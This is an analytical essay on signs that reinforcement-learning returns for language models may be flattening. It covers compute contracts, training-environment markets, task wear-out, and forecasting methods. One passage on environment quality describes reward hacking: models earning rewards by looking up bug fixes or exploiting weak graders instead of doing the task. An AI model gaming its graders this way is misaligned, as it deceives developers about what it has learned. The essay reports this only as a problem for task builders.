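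xAI is a more extreme example of moving compute elsewhere. In 2026 it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI put the price at up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's later filing gives a maximum of $120.5 billion for a deal that runs into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. A company that hands a rival that much capacity might seem to have run out of uses for it. But xAI was planning a large expansion of Colossus 2 at the time, and Grok 4.7, which came out later under the SpaceXAI name, had a longer RL run than its predecessor.

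### Long contracts and old decisions

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Chips get about 30% more cost-effective each year, so tripling spending would normally buy about four times as much compute, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's recent growth. But the price of a GPU-hour has risen by roughly 30% in 2026, so the extra money may buy less than that. These figures matter for RL mainly because growth in total compute limits how fast RL can grow once it has caught up with the rest of the budget.

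Anthropic's future commitments are even larger but less informative. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends through 2045. Even the $70.7 billion is about 1.8 times the third quarter's annualized compute bill. Anthropic clearly expects to need far more compute, but most of the contracts would be just as useful for serving customers as for RL.

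Long contracts also delay the effect of a change of mind on spending. Anthropic says it bought much of its current capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its spending in late 2026 partly reflects what it believed in mid-2025. A company that lost faith in RL today could not quickly cut its bill, but it would change how it used the chips, which outsiders can't see. Anthropic's flexible contracts might give an earlier warning. Either party can end the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, whereas Anthropic can't leave its agreements with Google and Amazon unless the supplier commits a serious breach. If Anthropic cancelled the SpaceXAI deal, that would show it wanted less compute at that price, but the reason could be weaker demand or cheaper chips elsewhere rather than doubts about RL.

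### The figures that would help

Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX would provide better data on compute. Anthropic's filing gave a reliable total, but the company describes its compute as a single resource that all its workloads share and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

The most useful disclosure would be the number of chip-hours a developer used for RL each quarter, including RL experiments and the generation of RL data. Chip-hours would remove the effect of prices. Most R&D compute is used outside final training runs, so if experiments were left out, a developer that finished a large run and returned to smaller trials could appear to have cut RL. If R&D compute doubled from 100 units to 200, Anthropic's current accounts would look the same whether RL had grown from 40 units to 80 or shrunk from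 40 to 30 while pretraining and internal use accounted for the rest.

A fall in RL chip-hours over several quarters, while the rest of R&D compute kept growing, would be much stronger evidence of saturation than anything available now. Observers would still need to rule out a safety pause. They would also want the same figures for pretraining, because a developer that had just found a much better way to pretrain might cut RL for a while to free up compute for a new base model. OpenAI did the opposite when it put off a larger base model to concentrate on RL.

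## Does buying more training environments mean RL is running out of room?

Models can keep learning through RL only if they have tasks that still teach them something, and the number of chip-hours a developer uses doesn't show whether they do. Developers have been buying fast-growing quantities of tasks and the environments in which models attempt them. They may be replacing tasks that no longer teach their models anything or extending RL to more kinds of work, and their total spending doesn't show which. Task spending per dollar of RL compute is a somewhat better indicator, though outsiders can only estimate it roughly.

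### How a task wears out

A task is useful to RL only while some attempts succeed and others fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested using tasks with pass rates from 2–3% to about 70%. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of including a success, and the chance rises to 73% with 64 attempts and 92% with 128. Very hard tasks are therefore usable but need many more attempts. At a pass rate of 70%, nearly every group of 16 still includes both successes and failures, so the model can still learn from the task, but it is worth dropping because a harder task offers more room for improvement.

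A task with a pass rate of zero may be too hard for now or impossible. One founder would accept such a task only if a second expert had solved it without seeing the answer. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the model may start to solve the 0% tasks later in the run. A developer runs short of useful tasks when tasks become too easy faster than harder ones become learnable.

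In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can stop learning even with an unlimited supply of problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting lists and on multiplying whole numbers, using programs that generate endless problems at any chosen difficulty. They tracked the share of problems on which the model's attempts earned different rewards, which they call the effective prompt ratio. When the programs generated only easy problems, this ratio eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. When the programs drew from a very wide range of difficulties, the ratio stayed above zero but was low, because few of the problems were at a suitable difficulty for the model.

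The best approach was to raise the difficulty as the model improved. Whenever the model solved at least 90% of the problems at the hardest current level, the program added a harder one, and it eventually dropped the easiest. This produced the highest effective prompt ratio, and the model did as well as or better than with any fixed difficulty range.

Worn-out tasks also waste compute. Zeng and colleagues used an algorithm that discards problems whose attempts all earn the same reward and draws new ones until the batch is full. If the share of problems it keeps falls from 80% to 20%, the model has to attempt four times as many problems for each update. An outsider who saw RL compute rise might mistake this for a larger training effort, even though much of the extra compute went to discarded attempts.

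### What the market charges

Barber and Denain's interviews, published in January 2026, give the most detailed public account of prices. The price of a simple website copy comes from Kourabi and Patel.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
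| Vendor contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

A replica of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one. If each is used for 300 tasks, a $300,000 replica of Slack adds $1,000 to the cost of each task, and a $20,000 website adds $67.

Mathematics problems are far cheaper to build. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $3.80 per problem, so a typical task on the environment market costs roughly 50 to 500 times as much. A developer that moved from mathematics to office work could spend much more on tasks even if it trained on fewer of them. Barber and Denain's interviewees described such a move. One thought that demand for mathematics might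 be shrinking, and a founder said that skills learned from it transfer less well to other work. Another founder expected "enterprise workflows", such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, to "explode" in 2026.

The interviewees' main worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up the solution online or find a later version of the code that contains the fix. One founder said making a grader robust takes "many many iterations". A task with a weak grader seems exhausted early, because its pass rate climbs past 70% while the model learns only how to exploit the grader. A developer that replaces such tasks is fixing defects in what it bought, and may be far from the limit of what RL can teach.

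Quality control is also the main limit on supply. Managers have to keep contractors motivated, check that they aren't using language models to write the tasks, and verify the results. A researcher at an AI developer complained of many useless environments built from buggy, hastily generated copies of websites. One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by how hard it was to produce more tasks at the required quality. If demand rises faster than vendors can expand, some of the extra spending will go to higher prices instead of more tasks.

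### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

The best-known figure comes from a September 2025 article in The Information, *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI 'Co-Workers'*, which reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Anthropic may have spent much less. The Information also reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030 on data, a broader category than environments.

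Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was spending far less, "on the order of" tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments. It expected this to probably grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Starting from $50 million, that would be $150 million to $250 million, at most a quarter of the amount Anthropic had reportedly discussed. A venture-capital firm has little reason to understate the size of a promising market, which makes the low figure more credible. Both figures could still be accurate, because Wing VC estimated vendor contracts in two areas and The Information described a possible budget.

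On either figure, Anthropic spends much less on environments than on compute. Tom's Hardware estimated the company's compute bill for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Half a year of environment spending at the $1 billion figure would be at most about 8% of that bill, and at Wing VC's figures it would be 1% to 2%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* puts OpenAI's projected training spending for 2025 at more than $9 billion, so $1 billion on data would be about 11%. The Decoder later reported that OpenAI expected training costs to reach nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade. If that total covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $88 billion a year. Spending in 2030 would probably be well above that average, so $8 billion on data would be less than 9% of that year's training budget. OpenAI seems to have planned for data spending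 to grow eightfold without taking a larger share of the training budget. But these projections date from different times, so a small change in the share means little.

They also conflict with another set of documents. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast in which the cost of acquiring training data falls from $500 million to $200 million a year. It isn't clear which forecast is newer.

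Growth in environment buying has to be compared with growth in compute. Anthropic's compute bill is rising about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is in the middle of Wing VC's range for the growth in Anthropic's environment buying, so the company could be spending the same amount on environments relative to compute as before.

### Replacing old tasks or adding new kinds of work

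Data companies have seen demand shift quickly towards RL. In February 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quoted Chetan Rane, a product head at the data company Scale AI, as saying that more than half of the company's training work involved RL. Six months earlier, the share had probably been less than a quarter.

Rane's explanation suggests that developers are buying environments to cover new areas rather than to replace old ones. He said that some developers were concentrating on coding, others on business customers, and others perhaps on consumers, and that RL had fundamental limits in preparing a model for situations it hadn't trained on. If a skill learned in accounting does little for customer service, a developer needs separate tasks for each, and its bill will grow even if RL works as well as ever in both.

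ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reported in November 2026 that American data companies were selling Chinese developers roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including RL environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* traces the figure to Forbes, which described it as the yearly spending of the six largest Chinese developers. The EconoTimes article also notes that no separate estimate exists for environments. In January, Kourabi and Patel had judged that most Chinese developers were only beginning to scale RL, and they put post-training at Qwen, Alibaba's model team, at around 5% of its pretraining compute.

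A developer that has just started scaling RL has had little chance to use up its tasks. It buys more environments because it expects easy gains from RL. Developers also buy heavily once they have used up their first tasks, so a large order is weak evidence of either situation.

The kind of task a developer buys is more informative. Coding is one of the oldest areas of RL, and a founder told Barber and Denain that orders had moved from bug fixes checked by simple tests to environments where the model works with an issue tracker and a code editor, as an engineer would. Kourabi and Patel believe companies are buying defunct startups for their private code, which vendors and developers can turn into tasks. ChinaTalk also describes vendors spending huge sums on companies' code.

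Public code yields fewer tasks than its volume suggests. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a benchmark whose automated pipeline started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public repositories. The pipeline kept only changes that had a clear description of the problem and tests that failed before the fix and passed after it, which left 21,336 tasks, less than 5%. Any developer can run the same pipeline on the same code, so a company that pays for private code probably finds the public supply inadequate.

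Buying more training environments is evidence of a task shortage, but it is also evidence against flattening returns. If a developer had noticed that more RL on code no longer improved its models, we would expect it to buy fewer code tasks.

### A test on a stalled model

The direct way to test whether a model has stalled for lack of suitable tasks is to give it new ones. Zeng and colleagues did this with ProRL-1.5B-v2, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Other researchers had already trained it with RL for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic, science and instruction following, until its performance levelled off.

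For the new tasks, Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand. Each is a program that generates problems, adjusts their difficulty, and checks the answers. In some, the model has to solve Sudoku puzzles, find the antiderivative of a function, or work out what a competition program would output without running it. The environments can check answers that would be hard to compute. For example, a program can fill in a Sudoku grid, erase some of the numbers, and check the model's answer against the rules without solving the puzzle.

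They then compared further training on these environments with further training on the old problems, using the average score on six math, programming and logic benchmarks.

| Further training | Extra GPU-hours | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 400 new adaptive environments | about 1,100 | 3.37 points |
| Original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |

The new tasks produced almost seven times the gain with less than a third of the compute. RL could therefore still teach the model more after it reached its limit on the old problems, as we would expect if the problem was a shortage of tasks.

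The small gain from the old problems is less striking than it looks, though, because the continued run added only 3,600 GPU-hours to 20,000. That is an increase of 18%, or 0.07 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. A gain of 0.49 points therefore works out at about 7 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is low but similar to what Cursor reported between its first two Composer models. The continued run alone isn't enough to tell whether returns had flattened or the step was just too small to show much. The evidence of a task shortage comes from the contrast with the new tasks, which raised scores sharply with only about 5% more compute.

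The comparison also changed several things at once. The new environments covered different skills, and their difficulty adapted to the model. The original ProRL team did the continued run, so the training settings may have differed too. The run on the new tasks ended after about 1,100 GPU-hours, too early to show when those tasks would also stop improving the model.

In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues found that the new environments also helped a model that had never been through RL for reasoning, and so had not exhausted any old tasks. They trained copies of this 1.5-billion-parameter model on either the 400 environments or DeepMath-103K. After the same number of steps, the copy trained on the environments scored about 2 points higher on average. This partly reflects the environments' broader coverage, since DeepMath-103K contains only mathematics and two of the six benchmarks test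 other skills. But a developer would have reason to buy the environments whether or not its old tasks had stopped working, so the purchase alone would not show that they had.

Variety seems to matter more than volume. In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 environments not used in training. All four models did better with more environments, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems. Tan and colleagues likewise found that a much larger set of similar problems brought little extra improvement. Buying many new kinds of environment may therefore improve a model when buying more of the same would not.

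### Task spending per dollar of RL compute

Total spending on tasks rises whenever RL grows, so a better sign is the task share, which here means spending on tasks and environments divided by spending on RL compute. For a single task, it is

task share = price of the task / (attempts per run × tokens per attempt × price per token × number of runs)

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated the denominator of this formula in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed 64 attempts at each task per run, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1, and 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, xAI's price for Grok 4's output. The compute for one task then costs $480 per run, or $2,400 over five research and production runs. A task costing $200 to $2,000 would add 8% to 83% to that compute cost.

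The $2,400 is a forecast, although Barber and Denain cite it as the amount developers spend. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that an attempt took about 100,000 tokens and expected that to grow fivefold within a year. At 100,000 tokens, the compute for a task costs $480 over the five runs, which is the basis for their remark that spending much less than about $500 on a task was already inefficient. They write for Mechanize, a company that builds RL tasks and gains if developers accept the argument for paying more.

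| Tokens per attempt | Compute per task over five runs | Share for a $200 task | Share for a $2,000 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $480 | 42% | 417% |
| 500,000 | $2,400 | 8% | 83% |
| 2,500,000 | $12,000 | 2% | 17% |

The price per token is another weak point, because customers pay much more than it costs to run a model. At Anthropic's ratio of serving costs to revenue in the first half of 2026, compute priced at $2,400 for customers would cost the developer about $360. Erdil and colleagues use the full price because a developer could sell the same chip time to customers. That is reasonable if the developer can't meet demand, but less so if it has idle chips.

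Based on Xiaomi's published figures, the run for its Pro model cost about $55 each time it used a task. If Xiaomi had used a different task every time and paid $200 for each, the tasks would have cost $9.4 million, more than three times as much as the run. Xiaomi probably got most of its tasks more cheaply, repeated them, or spread their cost over many runs. The January price range covers tasks from specialist vendors, and the average task in a large run may cost far less.

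Although the size of the share is so uncertain, a change in it could still be informative if it were measured the same way each time. Erdil and colleagues argue that tasks and compute complement each other, so spending heavily on one while neglecting the other wastes most of the money. They expected developers to increase spending on both in proportion. If they are right, the share should stay roughly constant while RL scaling is healthy, and a steady rise would need an explanation.

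Spending on tasks may be rising relative to spending on training runs because tasks wear out faster. Suppose a $1,000 task stays useful for five runs that each cost $480. The task then costs 42% as much as the runs. If the model improves so quickly that the task lasts for only two runs, the ratio rises to 104%, even though the task and each run cost the same as before. The ratio can also rise if harder tasks take experts longer to write. Or the developer may have been spending too little on tasks and is now correcting the mistake, which would raise the ratio for a while and then stop.

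Test scores help to separate these possibilities. If the share and the scores both rise, the developer is spending more on tasks and getting a better model. If the share rises for a year while scores stay flat on a sound test with room for improvement, new tasks are no longer improving the developer's model as Zeng and colleagues' environments improved theirs. The tasks may be poor, or the RL method may have reached its limit for that base model. The developer can tell which from the pass rate on the new tasks during training. If it rises but scores elsewhere don't, the model is learning tricks or narrow skills from the tasks. If it barely changes even on tasks that the model sometimes solves, the method or the base model is more likely the limit.

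Flat scores and a falling share of spending on environments suggest that the developer has added chips without enough new tasks to use them on, so better tasks could restore progress. Erdil and colleagues' title describes this waste.

If tasks made up a large share of RL spending, that spending would also catch up with pretraining spending sooner. Suppose RL compute costs 20% as much as pretraining. A tenfold increase in RL would multiply the total training cost by 2.5 if tasks were free, but by 3.4 if each dollar of RL compute required another 83 cents of tasks.

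### Why the share is hard to read

Vendors' revenue could fall while the supply of tasks grows, because developers also build tasks themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently, which lets developers avoid vendors' profit margins, keep their training plans secret, and use their own expertise in fields such as AI research. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI is building its own team to manage human experts, and xAI has hired such people directly since it started. Some vendors' revenue can also rise without any growth in the market. Scale AI had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, before the boom in environments, and lost much of its business from other developers after Meta absorbed most of the company. Part of its rivals' later growth is work that Scale used to do.

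A developer could replace its whole stock of training environments with synthetic tasks without any visible rise in spending, which can hide how quickly the old environments stopped being useful. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, a method in which a language model plants bugs in working code and a program keeps those that break at least one existing test. They believe frontier developers combine such bugs with tasks drawn from real code changes. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, and Cursor greatly increased its use of synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5.

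How far generated tasks can replace hand-crafted ones is disputed. Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, developers would come to favour fewer, expensive hand-crafted tasks over cheap generated ones. Cursor's experience suggests that generated tasks were still useful in 2026. Zeng and colleagues' work supports both sides, since their programs generate unlimited problems but people had to write the programs. When they tried having frontier models write the environments, they found it hard to maintain quality without human help, because the models produced ambiguous instructions, unreliable problem generators, and checkers that couldn't handle varied answers. If newer models overcome these difficulties, the task share could fall sharply while RL continues to improve.

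Prices can change environments' share of spending for reasons unrelated to training. A developer that switches to exclusive contracts pays four to five times as much for the same tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic seems to be working with more than a dozen vendors to drive prices down, and that investors in those startups may end up covering part of the cost. The rise in GPU-hour prices in 2026 lowers the share even if a developer uses the same tasks and number of chips.

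Spending on environments can also fall while training on them continues, because developers can reuse them. OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop and train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for the user, and it can use them again for later models. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million in the year of purchase and nothing the year after, even though the training went on. Developers, especially those that are behind the leaders and don't yet have large RL systems, also use some environments to produce worked examples for ordinary supervised training. The cost of these environments counts towards the task share, but the compute they use isn't RL compute.

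## How should the signs be weighed together?

Each sign, such as growing purchases of environments, can have several causes. But each explanation predicts a different combination of changes, so several signs together can distinguish between explanations that a single sign can't.

| Explanation | Gain per tenfold | RL-to-pretraining ratio | Releases | Spending elsewhere | Environment purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
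| Flattening returns | Falls on every sound test, because each tenfold increase teaches less | Falls, because compute earns more in other stages | Yearly gains shrink unless other improvements fill the gap | Rises, as chips leave RL | Fall in the areas with the most RL, because more tasks no longer help |
| Budget catch-up | Steady, because the method still works | Levels off at a high value, because RL can grow only as fast as the total | Yearly gains shrink, because each tenfold increase takes longer | Pretraining grows alongside RL, because scaling either now costs about the same | Rise in step with RL compute |
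| Task shortage | Falls on old tasks and recovers with new ones | Falls, because extra compute has too few tasks to work on | Yearly gains shrink in the areas short of tasks | Rises, as spare chips go to other uses | Rise faster than RL compute, because tasks wear out |
| Exhausted benchmarks | Falls on the old test only, because it has no points left | No change, because the test doesn't affect training | Dates stay regular, but gains look small | No change, for the same reason as the ratio | No change, for the same reason as the ratio |
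| Safety or supply limits | Steady once training resumes, because the method hasn't changed | Dips if only RL pauses | Gaps lengthen, because models wait for reviews or chips | Rises if a pause frees chips, falls if chips are short | Little change, because developers can stockpile tasks |
| No saturation | Steady, or higher with better recipes | Rises while RL is cheap, and can drop with a bigger base model | Yearly gains hold steady, however small each release is | Grows with the whole budget | Rise, because RL spreads to new kinds of work |

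Environment purchases rise in three of the six rows, including the last one, so growth in buying is very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a reason to expect heavy buying even when RL is still scaling well. It would seem reasonable for a developer to spend a twentieth of its budget on environments, which for OpenAI, at roughly $30 billion of spending in 2025, would be $1.5 billion. Better environments had also driven part of the existing trend, so developers have to keep finding them just to maintain that pace.

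Only a few combinations of signs fit a single explanation. If the gain per tenfold increase in compute falls on several sound tests, and the developer buys fewer programming tasks while its total compute keeps growing, the explanation is flattening returns. If a stalled model improves again once it trains on new tasks, it was short of tasks. A steady gain per tenfold increase, with shrinking yearly gains and a ratio above 1, points to budget catch-up. If scores stop rising on one test while models still improve on a harder test of the same skill, that points to an exhausted benchmark. A long gap that starts with an announced pause or a late data centre, and ends with a return to the old pace, points to safety or supply limits.

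The combinations for flattening returns and budget catch-up depend on the gain per tenfold increase in compute, which outsiders can rarely calculate. Without that figure, both look like slower yearly progress, and the ratio is the main way to tell them apart. Flattening returns and a task shortage differ mainly in what the developer buys.

Several explanations can also hold at once, or follow one another. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* described RL as limited by the supply of useful environments. It guessed that companies had the chips for about 30 times more RL compute than o3 had used, or about one and a half tenfold increases. It also guessed that gains would stay roughly proportional to the logarithm of compute for at least another two or three tenfold increases. If those guesses were right, developers would have run short of environments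 first and spare chips second, and gains would have flattened later, if at all.

### Updating on weak signs

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts with a 20% belief that returns to RL are flattening, and that a sign appears 60% of the time if returns are flattening and 40% of the time if they aren't. In 100 such situations, returns are flattening in 20, and the sign appears in 12 of those. It also appears in 32 of the other 80. Of the 44 situations with the sign, 12 involve flattening returns, so the observer's belief should rise to about 27%.

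Several signs are easier to combine using odds. A 20% belief is odds of 0.25 (20 to 80), and each independent sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, here 60 / 40 = 1.5. Three such signs raise the odds to 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.84, which is a probability of 46%.

Signs are often not independent. If a developer decides to train a larger base model, that one decision lowers the RL share of its compute, delays its next release, and moves its spending towards pretraining. Someone who has already counted the decision learns nothing more from these three signs, so their belief stays near 27%. It should be lower if the developer would have built the new base model anyway, for example because a new data centre had opened.

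| What the observer finds | Belief in flattening returns |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One sign | 27% |
| Three independent signs | 46% |
| Three signs from one cause | 27% |
| Three signs, where each one after the first is 90% likely if returns are flattening and 85% likely if not | 30% |
| Three independent signs, and two others that the observer looked for and didn't find | 27% |

The last row matters most in practice. A missing sign has a likelihood ratio of 40 / 60, which exactly cancels one that appeared. Someone who counts the warnings but ignores the quarters without any will arrive at 46% when the evidence supports 27%.

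News reports can lead to the same double counting. Barber and Denain repeat The Information's figure of more than $1 billion for Anthropic's possible spending on environments, so the two sources provide one piece of evidence. Similarly, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to restrict inference in its research clusters and hold back its largest RL run, so those two decisions should count as one event.

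The 60% and 40% are guesses, and the result depends on them. If the sign appeared 50% of the time without flattening, three independent signs would raise the belief only to 30%. A single sign that appeared 50% of the time with flattening and 5% without it would raise the belief to 71%. Matching that would take about six independent signs of the 60%/40% kind, so looking for one discriminating measurement is a better use of time than collecting weak signs.

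### What silence is worth

Developers have good reasons to publish an RL curve that climbs steadily, because it attracts customers, investors and staff, while one that levels off drives them away. Redwood Research discounted rumours of a big advance behind OpenAI's 2025 result in a mathematics olympiad partly because the company had strong incentives to hype it. But developers also have a reason to hide good results, since a recipe that works is a trade secret. They therefore often publish nothing, whether or not RL is working.

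How much a developer's silence should worry an observer depends on the developer's publishing habits. Suppose a secretive developer publishes an RL curve 30% of the time when returns are healthy and 10% of the time when they are flattening. The probability of silence is then 90% if returns are flattening and 70% if they are healthy, a likelihood ratio of 1.3, so silence raises a 20% belief that returns are flattening only to 24%. If an open developer publishes 90% of the time when returns are healthy and 30% of the time when they are flattening, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 7 and raises the same belief to 64%.

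A missing compute figure can also be a misleading warning sign. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, but Ord had no such figure for GPT-5. OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index still rose by 17 points in the 13 months after August 2025.

Forecasters have overestimated how much developers hide. At the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast that year's AI benchmark scores. Their median forecast for Cybench, a set of professional hacking-competition tasks, was 62%, but the best model reached 82%. Epoch AI attributes part of the underestimate to forecasters' belief that developers would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

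Published good news should also count for less, because the developer chooses which test to show. Suppose a test produces a straight, rising line 70% of the time if returns are healthy and 20% of the time if they are flattening. A good curve on a test that the developer named beforehand would lower the probability of flattening from 20% to 7%. But if the developer tries five independent tests and publishes the best-looking result, it will get at least one good curve 67% of the time even when returns are flattening. The same chart would then lower the probability only to 14%.

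### Early signs and visible signs

The signs that change first are not always visible to outsiders. The table ranks the five signs from an outsider's point of view, from 1 (best) to 5.

| Sign | Early | Hard to fake | Often observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per tenfold | 2: visible when the developer reports on the run | 4: the developer picks the test and the axis | 5: almost nobody publishes three scores at known compute |
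| RL-to-pretraining ratio | 3: changes in the model after the disappointing one | 5: the developer decides what counts as RL | 4: a handful of figures, often late |
| Release timing and yearly gains | 4: takes about a year to confirm | 2: dates are public and outsiders run many of the tests | 1: always |
| Spending elsewhere | 5: long contracts delay any change | 1: false figures in a stock-market filing carry legal penalties | 2: regular for companies that publish accounts |
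| Environment purchases | 1: developers order tasks before they train on them | 3: reports rely on leaks and on vendors with something to sell | 3: occasional press reports and interviews |

The ranking leaves out how well each sign distinguishes between the explanations, which would give a very different order. Release timing is easy to follow but distinguishes poorly, because yearly gains shrink in three rows of the first table. The gain per tenfold increase in compute is hard to obtain, but it is the only sign that measures returns directly.

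It also has a weakness that better disclosure wouldn't fix. Cheng and colleagues ran RL twice on the same 14-billion-parameter base model, once with about 48,000 mathematics problems and once with 5,000 programming problems added. Up to step 200, it was unclear whether either run was following a straight line or an S-curve. By step 350, the mathematics run was following the straight line more closely, while the mixed run had bent towards a plateau. Even with every measurement available, the warning appeared only in the mixed run, and only in its second half.

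Compute use is becoming easier to observe. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* announced estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates help in judging how fast RL could grow once it has caught up with the compute budget. They are less useful for identifying how much compute goes to RL, because RL takes place in both research and training.

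Inside a company the order changes. The earliest sign is probably the share of training problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail.

### Forecasts that people have already registered

Anyone who decides what counts as a slowdown after seeing the data can usually find one. Stating the criteria in advance prevents this, and prediction markets offer several examples of it being done well or badly.

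Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models* is the closest to a forecast about RL. Its traders bet on whether a leading model would use more FLOP for fine-tuning than for pretraining before 2026. Fine-tuning includes all RL, but also training on synthetic data and additional supervised training, so a "yes" would not mean that RL alone had overtaken pretraining. The creator reopened the market in January 2026 because the answer was unclear, and offered to settle it early if someone produced FLOP figures from a 2025 run. Traders' best candidate was Grok 4, based on xAI's chart. After the reopening, they put the chance at 37%. If the answer is still unclear at the end of 2026, the market will resolve as not applicable. Cursor said that post-training had used more compute than pretraining for a model it released in February 2026, but that was shortly after the market's deadline.

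Another flaw in the Manifold question is that a model qualifies only if it beats the previous year's best at predicting ordinary text. A model trained with a great deal of RL on an old base could therefore be the best in the world and still not qualify. METR (2025) rejected that measure in a survey on AI acceleration because it misses improvements from post-training, such as reasoning models. The survey instead defined progress by the judgement of a hypothetical expert panel with access to benchmarks and other investigations.

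Vague criteria cause more trouble. Manifold's *Will GPT5 show clear signs of diminishing returns?* would resolve "yes" if the model's cost was clearly rising faster than its capabilities. Healthy scaling also meets that criterion, since each equal gain costs about ten times as much as the one before. Ambiguous results counted as "no", which made that outcome more likely. In Manifold's *Will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall*, traders disagreed about whether steady but slower improvement would count as a wall.

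A numerical threshold can fail to settle a question if the starting point isn't specified. On a Manifold market about whether METR's doubling time would return to about six months, one trader calculated 6.5 months from o3 to GPT-5 and thought the question was settled. Another replied that o3 had been above the trend, so starting from it made later growth look slow.

Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* has much better criteria, which it shares with AI Digest's 2026 survey. It resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December. If Epoch AI changes its method, a named judge, Eli Lifland, may adjust the scores or declare the result ambiguous. He can also adjust or disqualify scores inflated by leaked answers. A system doesn't count if it costs more to run than paying a person to do the same tasks, or if a grader unfairly picks the best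 of many attempts. At one point traders gave a 54% chance to a score between 170 and 180 and about 10% to anything below 165. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 has since ruled out anything below 165, unless the scale changes. According to Manifold, the top score was 154 in December 2025, so Epoch AI's trend of 14 to 15 points a year implied about 168 or 169 a year later, which is lower than the traders expected.

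This question and the survey both measure progress from all sources. The survey, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, covers benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. Such questions can show that progress has slowed, but not why.

Results from 2025 show why excluding conditions matter. The median forecaster expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual best was 80.9%, which could have been mistaken for a slowdown. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems explained the miss, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit found a rate of at least 16.4%. A forecast that excluded tests with many faulty problems would have produced no result, rather than falsely indicating a slowdown.

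Expert opinion is a poor source of thresholds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive-programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. If someone had defined a slowdown as scores falling below the experts' forecast, progress could have slowed severely without meeting that definition.

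### Two forecasts written in advance

A useful forecast specifies the sign, the threshold, the date, and the conditions that would make the result meaningless. It should also include the probability of the result under each explanation, so that nobody can choose the likelihood ratio afterwards. The numbers below are illustrative, and the probabilities assume that someone publishes a qualifying report.

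| | Flattening returns | Task shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Gain per tenfold over two successive tenfold increases in RL compute, from one base model | A stalled model's gain from new tasks, compared with its gain from the same extra compute on old tasks |
| Source | A developer's report with RL costs and scores at three or more points in a run that cost at least $10 million | A report in which one team trains copies of the model both ways, with the same settings |
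| Test | At least 1,000 problems that the model never trained on, with all scores between 20% and 80% | At least 2,500 problems from outside both sets of tasks, on skills that both sets train |
| Threshold | The later gain, in log-odds, is less than half the earlier one | New tasks add at least 3 points, and at least three times as much as old tasks |
| Date | 31 December 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
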